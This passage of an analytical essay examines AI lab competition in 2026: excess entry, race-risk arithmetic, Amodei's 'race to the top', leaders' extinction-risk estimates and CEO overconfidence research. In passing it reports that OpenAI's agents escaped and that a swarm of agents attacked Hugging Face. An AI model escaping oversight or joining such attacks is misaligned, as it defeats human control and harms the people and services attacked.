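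The feared rival has also changed. Altman feared Google, while Amodei now says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. *If Anyone Builds It* objects that AI researchers now cite China to justify their work, although OpenAI's founders did not give that reason at the start. This could mean that people who want to build AI look for a rival to justify it. But Chinese labs are much stronger than they were in 2015.

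### Whether there are too many labs

"Excess entry" has meant that the average entrant loses money. A market could also have too many firms because they duplicate one another's work, or because each new firm increases a danger to outsiders. AI may have too many labs by one of these standards and not by another.

The evidence on losses is mixed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third. Anthropic was profitable in both quarters by its own adjusted measure, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

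Yet Anthropic has reported a net loss every year since its founding, including $66.3 billion in the profitable second quarter alone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*, explains that the loss arose because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as the company did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disregards this loss and considers the company profitable because its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion.

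Other labs are further from making money. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to 金融界's *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The average of OpenAI's and Anthropic's second-quarter results is an operating loss of about $5.7 billion. xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $350 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026).

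The average independent lab still seems to lose money, but this is weaker evidence of excess entry than it was in 2025, when Anthropic did not expect a profitable year until at least 2028. A lab's early losses may be investments that pay off later, unlike the $10 a student lost for good in Camerer and Lovallo's game. But they may not pay off, and Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Looking only at the famous labs also leaves out those that did not survive.

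The number of labs depends on which companies count as frontier labs. 凤凰网 reports AI revenues for four American companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and six Chinese ones (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot). Adding Meta and Safe Superintelligence makes 12. They spend heavily to train models that do many of the same things, which is wasteful, but competition also benefits customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

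For outsiders, whether there are too many labs depends on whether one more raises or lowers the chance of disaster. Profits are no evidence either way, because a profitable lab can afford to build more dangerous systems, and its success may attract more founders.

### Five labs that each expect to be safer

Imagine four labs that are equally likely to be the first to build very powerful AI. A fifth founder believes that each of them would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it got there first, but that a new lab would have only a 5% chance. The founder expects all five to be equally likely to win. Without the new lab, the risk is 20%. With it, the risk is

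(4 × 20% + 5%) / 5 = 17%.

The founder concludes that entering the race would cut the risk by 3 percentage points.

If all five founders make the same estimate about their own lab and its rivals, at most one of them can be right, since a lab cannot have both a 5% and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Even a more modest claim cannot be true of all five. Let *S* be the sum of the five labs' true risks. A lab with risk *r* is safer than the average of the other four if

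*r* < (*S* − *r*) / 4,

which simplifies to *r* < *S* / 5. Every lab would therefore have to be safer than the average of all five, which is impossible.

If five founders each believe that their own lab lowers the overall risk, at least one of them must be wrong, but the other four could be right. For example, if four labs each had a risk of 5% and the fifth had a risk of 60%, each of the four careful labs would reduce the overall risk from 18.75% to 16% by taking part. The arithmetic doesn't show which founder is wrong.

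Founders can make this mistake without overrating their own labs. If all five labs really have a 5% risk, every founder is right about their own lab and too suspicious of the others. The fifth lab then makes no difference, which would also be true if all five had a 20% risk.

The founders also made their judgments at different times. Suppose five labs open one after another, with risks of 20%, 16%, 12%, 8% and 4%. Each new lab lowers the average risk, from 20% to 18%, 16%, 14% and finally 12%, so all four later founders were right to think their lab would help. By the end, however, the second lab is more dangerous than the average of its rivals and would help most by leaving, so a good reason for founding a lab may not remain a good reason to keep it open.

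In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival met this description, and founders who think they are unusually careful will rarely decide that one does.

The calculation also assumes that the new lab has a one-in-five chance of winning. If its real chance is 5% and the other four labs share the remaining 95%, the risk falls only from 20% to 19.25%.

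### The cost of faster racing

Another competitor may make every lab hurry. Suppose the fifth lab's arrival raises the risk at every lab, including the fifth, by the same number of percentage points.

| Added by faster racing | Overall risk if the founder is right about the labs | Overall risk if the new lab is no safer than the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 17% | 20% |
| 2 points | 19% | 22% |
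| 3 points | 20% | 23% |
| 5 points | 22% | 25% |

If racing adds more than 3 points of risk, entering raises the overall risk even when the founder is right about how safe every lab would be without the race. If it adds more than 4 points, even a lab that would otherwise have no risk raises the overall risk, because its safety helps only in the one case in five where it wins, while its entry adds danger whoever wins.

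Altman's argument in 2015 and Musk's in 2025 both left out this cost. They reasoned that AI would arrive whatever they did, but even if that is true, a new lab can affect how soon it arrives and how carefully others build it. DeepMind apparently reacted to OpenAI's founding even before the public announcement. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, raised a related problem with Musk. He wrote that if OpenAI published its research but could not seriously compete with Google, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy its advances.

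More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way to slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that most of Amodei's plan for pacing development has to apply to the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

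This suggests that competition increases the risk, but it doesn't show how much any one lab adds. A second lab turns a monopoly into a race, while a twelfth may change very little. Someone founding a lab today could argue that the damage is already done, but that argument would not have justified founding OpenAI in 2015.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main reply is that a careful lab can make its rivals safer. In the five-lab example, the newcomer leaves the other labs' safety unchanged or makes it worse. Amodei argues that Anthropic improves their safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top".

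He says this can happen when other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, when good practices attract talented people and competitors have to match them, and when detailed public analyses of the risks help society oversee the whole industry. He stresses that the idea does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most specific evidence is about hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says he has seen similar effects with customers and the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody coordinates them.

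This could reverse the result of the example. Suppose that faster racing adds 4 points of risk to every lab, which would raise the founder's estimate of the overall risk from 17% to 21%. If the new lab also persuades each of the other four to adopt practices that reduce its risk by 5 points, those labs end up at 19% and the newcomer at 9%. The overall risk is then

(4 × 19% + 9%) / 5 = 17%.

More importantly, every founder could now be right. Suppose five equally careful labs each start with a 20% risk. Each invents a different safeguard that all the others adopt, which cuts everyone's risk by 3 points, but each also adds 1 point by speeding up the race. With all five labs, the risk is 20 − 15 + 5 = 10%. If any one of them were missing, it would be 20 − 12 + 4 = 12%. Each lab therefore reduces the risk, although none is safer than the others.

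A lab also doesn't have to build powerful AI first to have this effect, so the argument depends less on the founder's chance of success. That chance still matters somewhat, because Amodei says the race to the top works better from the lead. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The main question is whether a leading lab's good influence grows faster than the pressure it puts on everybody else.

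### What would show that it works

The best evidence would be cases where Anthropic adopted a burdensome practice that no government was demanding, and rivals soon followed. The argument would be stronger if the companies that competed hardest with Anthropic for staff followed first. Rivals' internal discussions could show whether they were responding to lost recruits, and Anthropic could publish dated records of what candidates told the companies they rejected. We would also need evidence that the practices reduced dangerous behaviour, and an estimate of how much Anthropic's own models had sped up its competitors.

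Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's policy, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. But Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that the similarity between frameworks does not prove Anthropic caused it, because all the labs faced similar pressure from regulators.

Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators (outside experts with access much like an employee's) has the same problem. Amodei announced it in September 2026 and called on governments to require it of other companies. By November, he had reported that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry. If other labs now admit evaluators, they may be following Anthropic or responding to the government. Anthropic may also have influenced the government, which would still count in Amodei's favour.

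Labs can copy weaker promises too. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause and promised instead to publish safety goals and grade itself against them, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the research organisation GovAI largely agreed with this reasoning but warned that many other companies had based their frameworks on Anthropic's.

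Ten months before Anthropic changed its policy, OpenAI had given itself room to relax its requirements in response to a rival, so Anthropic did not start the retreat. But a race to the top requires a lab's competitors to follow its lead, and a lab that drops a promise because its competitors are moving faster is following them instead, at least on that issue.

### Critics of Amodei's proposals

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions outweigh his worries, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. For instance, requiring every lab to adopt the testing Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

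This is a reason to discount Amodei's own account of his influence, but a rule can help Anthropic and still make AI safer. The race to the top is supposed to make responsible behaviour profitable. Karpf's argument is more damaging where safety and profit conflict, because Anthropic's policy change in February was the kind of revision he predicts.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the lab staff beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and that paying them similar salaries would make them depend on the industry's own funders. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. He thinks bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks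 to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

If Karpf is right about the evaluators, it will also be harder to tell whether the race to the top is working, because their reports would be some of the best evidence. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would cover audits and embedded evaluators, which partly answers the objection about enforcement. The legislation would answer the objection about independence only if someone other than the labs chose and paid the evaluators.

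## Why lab leaders state high risks and still build

Many AI lab leaders call their technology dangerous, though we might expect them to call it safe if they were simply overoptimistic founders. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), and Anthropic kept building it. Such warnings are probably the best objection to using research on founders to judge what these leaders say about danger.

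### What the leaders say

The table collects statements from leaders of companies that build AI or supply its chips. Reports of Elon Musk's figure differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives up to 20%, while Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists 10–30%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Sundar Pichai, and Fortune (2026) reports the view of Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who founded AMI Labs, and Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, quotes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Shane Legg's estimate is much older than the rest, but few other founders have given a number.

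| Leader | Position | Date | Estimate or statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Founder, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Musk | Founder, xAI | Reported September 2026 | Up to 20%, or 10–30% |
| Altman | Founder, OpenAI | November 2026 | No figure; would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future |
| Legg | Founder, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that humans die out within a year of roughly human-level AI |
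| Pichai | Appointed, Google | June 2025 | Underlying risk "pretty high", but people will rally |
| Ibrahim | Appointed, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Chance of extinction is "not zero" |
| Wang | Appointed, Meta | November 2026 | No figure; hard to imagine controlling AI that improves itself without constraint |
| Zuckerberg | Founder, Meta | April 2024 | Nothing due in the next year comes close to an existential risk |
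| LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs | 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Huang | Founder, Nvidia | September 2026 | Worries are "made up" |

Founders gave both the highest risk estimates and the firmest dismissals, so founding a company doesn't seem to shift people's views of the danger in one direction. The estimates also refer to different events. Legg was talking about extinction, but Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a disaster that most people survive.

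AI researchers give similar figures. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, gives a figure of 10–20%, though Scribner quotes him as calling any such number "a wild guess".

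People with good records at short-term forecasting are much less worried. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters and experts about threats to humanity. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median estimate of any group, a 4.75% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, according to Shendruk. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests) said about 0.4%. They gave these estimates before ChatGPT was released, and a good record on elections or oil prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

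The lab leaders who give numerical risk estimates are about as worried as typical researchers and far more worried than superforecasters. They don't resemble founders who entered because they thought the risk was low, so the earlier correction for selection doesn't apply to them.

### The calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The next day Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. He saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

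Amodei published his call to slow down that Saturday and gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

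In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Within hours, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin, 2026) and, according to ABC7, that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation. Musk also backed the call, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Later that month, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, Compton and Lachter, 2026).

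These leaders clearly don't deny the danger. But none of them proposed to stop building, and there are several possible explanations for that.

### Hopeful about oneself, gloomy about everyone else

A person can be too optimistic about their own prospects without being optimistic about the world. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, asked 258 students to compare their chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot has pointed out that people who are hopeful about their own future are often pessimistic about their country's.

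An AI catastrophe doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the lab leaders too. Their optimism would have to be about their lab. Imagine four labs that are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The leader of one believes that it would cause a catastrophe 2% of the time if it won, and that each of its rivals would do so 26% of the time. The overall risk is then

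(2% + 3 × 26%) / 4 = 20%.

If the leader's lab is no safer than the others, the overall risk is 26%. The leader's public estimate of 20% is then only 6 percentage points too low, but their private estimate for their own lab is too low by a factor of 13. A high stated risk is therefore weak evidence that a leader judges their own lab's risk accurately.

People who distrusted the existing labs have founded one new lab after another, which suggests that some leaders do think this way. But Amodei doesn't sound gloomy about everyone else. He gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) he says he believes deeply in humanity's "ability to prevail". Pichai argues that the higher the risk gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. Hubinger is worried about his own lab, which he says has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

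We could test this explanation if leaders published separate risk estimates for their own lab and each rival, but we can't make that comparison from a single figure for the whole world.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies. Customers who hear that an AI is powerful enough to end the world may conclude that it can also handle ordinary work such as accounting. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some people took it for "fear marketing", according to Axios.

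Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military uses of AI while executives get rich. Shendruk makes a similar complaint and points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Some critics also suspect that big labs want rules so strict that only they could meet them.

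Alexander replies that several leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in 2026.

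Altman's early warnings are less convincing evidence of sincerity than Amodei's remarks in 2013, which are harder to explain as a sales pitch. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before OpenAI existed but only three months before he wrote to Musk about starting a lab. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that talented executives could at the time raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders with such warnings.

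Alexander also argues that independent experts are as worried as the companies, and the survey of researchers supports this. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned. He wrote in his announcement, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives soften it in public.

If warning of extinction were good for business, more companies would probably do it. Huang would gain as much as anyone from exaggerated claims about AI's power, yet he dismisses the danger. Altman's later statements are also hard to reconcile with the lobbying theory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reports that by 2025 he had adopted a more optimistic tone and told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A company that hoped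 to shut out its rivals through licensing would have supported such a requirement.

But leaders can still benefit from stating a belief they sincerely hold. Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI grew, then returned in 2026, after its agents had escaped and the public had become alarmed. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh. They had fallen below their initial price the week before, so the announcement may not explain the whole rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. Marketing may help explain when leaders warn of the risks and how strongly, but it is a poor explanation of why they hold these beliefs.

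### Accepting the risk

Leaders may also judge the risk accurately and decide that it is worth taking. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because of its benefits for science, medicine and national security.

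If building AI has a 25% chance of disaster and a 75% chance of great success, it beats never having AI only if the disaster is less than three times as bad as the success is good. That assumption is hard to defend if the disaster is extinction, and the leaders would be taking the risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, so even a 10% risk from AI would be 10,000 times their limit.

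The comparison with bridges leaves out competition. If an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, a rival doesn't usually build a worse one in the same place. AI leaders think a rival would build a worse system if they held back. If they are right, a leader should decide whether to build by judging how the lab changes the risk, not by how large the risk is. One lab might lower the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 25% and another might raise it from 24% to 25%, yet both leaders could honestly say that the risk is 25%.

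The benefits are also a weak argument against building more slowly. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This comparison counts only people alive today. A leader who thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk should want the delay, provided that rivals can't use the time to catch up.

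In November Anthropic took small first steps to slow AI development. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve later ones. Amodei said this wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

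In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Amodei's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. He compares the labs to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he asked for in September. However, the labs could keep improving their models by other means during each wait.

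The gap between 14 and 90 days fits a leader who takes the danger seriously but will not fall far behind competitors. It would also fit a leader who prefers proposing rules to following them. Amodei writes that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he overestimates how well developers can control AI, his acceptance of the risk rests partly on that mistake, even though he says the risk is high.

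### Whether the stated figures are too low

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that lab leaders understate the danger even when they give alarming numbers. It compares them to a contractor who, having never built a bridge, says there is "maybe a 20 percent chance" of running into problems. It suggests that people give such numbers when they can't deny the risk but don't want to worry anyone. It attributes the understatement to the planning fallacy and the optimism typical of people who start companies, and says some leaders have probably never really imagined the catastrophe they describe.

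Research on founders supports part of this argument. We can split a leader's estimate into the chance that the safety plan fails and the chance that failure leads to catastrophe. A leader who puts the first at 40% and the second at 50% will say the risk is 20%. If such plans fail 80% of the time, the risk is 40%. The record of overdue projects and overconfident founders is a reason to raise the first number, but it provides no evidence about the second because it doesn't show what happens when people lose control of a superintelligence.

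Leaders could be wrong about the second number in either direction. The superforecasters' answers suggest that it should be much lower. People who went into AI because they feared it may also have started with estimates that were too high, and colleagues who share their fears won't correct them. Shendruk doubts that any of these figures deserve attention, because they are guesses rather than measurements and averaging them doesn't change that.

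That objection goes a little too far, because a guess can still show what someone believes, and we can ask whether their actions fit that belief. But the objection does make overprecision a more serious problem than optimism or pessimism. Amodei's earlier range for a civilisation-scale catastrophe was 10–25%, while other informed people have given figures from under 1% to over 95%. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" probably reflects the state of the evidence better than Amodei's range, though it may sound evasive.

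### When overconfident executives harm other people

Leaders who judge AI's dangers well might still take too many risks with their own company's products. Economists have looked for a similar pattern in ordinary companies, using a measure from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005).

The measure uses stock options, which let an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If a chief executive can buy at $50 and the shares trade at $90, buying and selling immediately would bring in $40 a share. Waiting might bring in more, but the executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company, so a cautious person would usually take the money and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate counted chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options with five years left to run when the share price was at least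 67% above the fixed price.

Executives who waited did not, on average, earn more than they would have by selling and buying a fund that tracked the market, which suggests that they were not waiting because of private information. A taste for risk or a wish to reassure investors is harder to rule out.

In a sample of 477 large American companies, the overconfident executives invested more when their companies had spare cash and held back when they would have had to issue new shares. Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives thought investors undervalued their companies, and so disliked selling shares to fund projects. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other executives made an acquisition in 10% of years, overconfident ones would do so in about 15%. Share prices fell an average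 of 0.9% when overconfident executives announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for the others.

Overconfidence may also have benefits. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) found that a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose 25–35% when an overconfident chief executive arrived. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) found that such executives got more innovation out of the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. Boards may hire confident people when a company is about to try something new, so the executive may not have caused all of the increase.

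The clearest evidence of harm comes from banks. In *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis*, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to relax their lending standards and take on debt before a crisis, and then suffered more loan defaults. These executives seem to have misjudged a danger that their own decisions had increased. Critics fear something similar from AI labs. But the study mainly measured damage to the banks, so we can only infer how much reached borrowers and taxpayers.

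Research on physical harm is less direct. Kashmiri, Nicol and Arora (2017), in *Me, Myself, and I*, found that companies with narcissistic chief executives were more likely to have a crisis over a harmful product. Narcissism is not the same as overconfidence, and these companies also launched more new products. A company that launches 30% more products at the usual defect rate will have about 30% more defective products, even if its chief executive judges safety well.

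Pay could also produce a misleading link between measured overconfidence and risk-taking. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more product safety problems at companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options. Options reward share price gains more than they punish losses, so they can encourage even executives with accurate beliefs to take risks. Executives with many options also have more chances to hold on to them and so be classed as overconfident. The link between option pay and safety problems was weaker when the chief executive was a founder, which is mildly reassuring about founder-led labs.

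Pressure can lead companies to harm people even when their leaders aren't overconfident. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts. They suggest that managers cut spending on safety or pushed employees to work harder. An AI lab that rushes a test to keep up with a rival could also cause harm, even if its leader fully understands the danger.

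The stock-option measure shows how well executives expect their own company to do. The bank results suggest that someone who overrates their company may also underrate the danger it creates, so we should be somewhat more sceptical when a confident leader describes their own lab as safe. But these results don't show how a lab changes its rivals' behaviour, which could matter more than its own accidents. The studies also didn't measure how dangerous executives thought their whole industry was, so they give no reason to move Amodei's 25% up or down.
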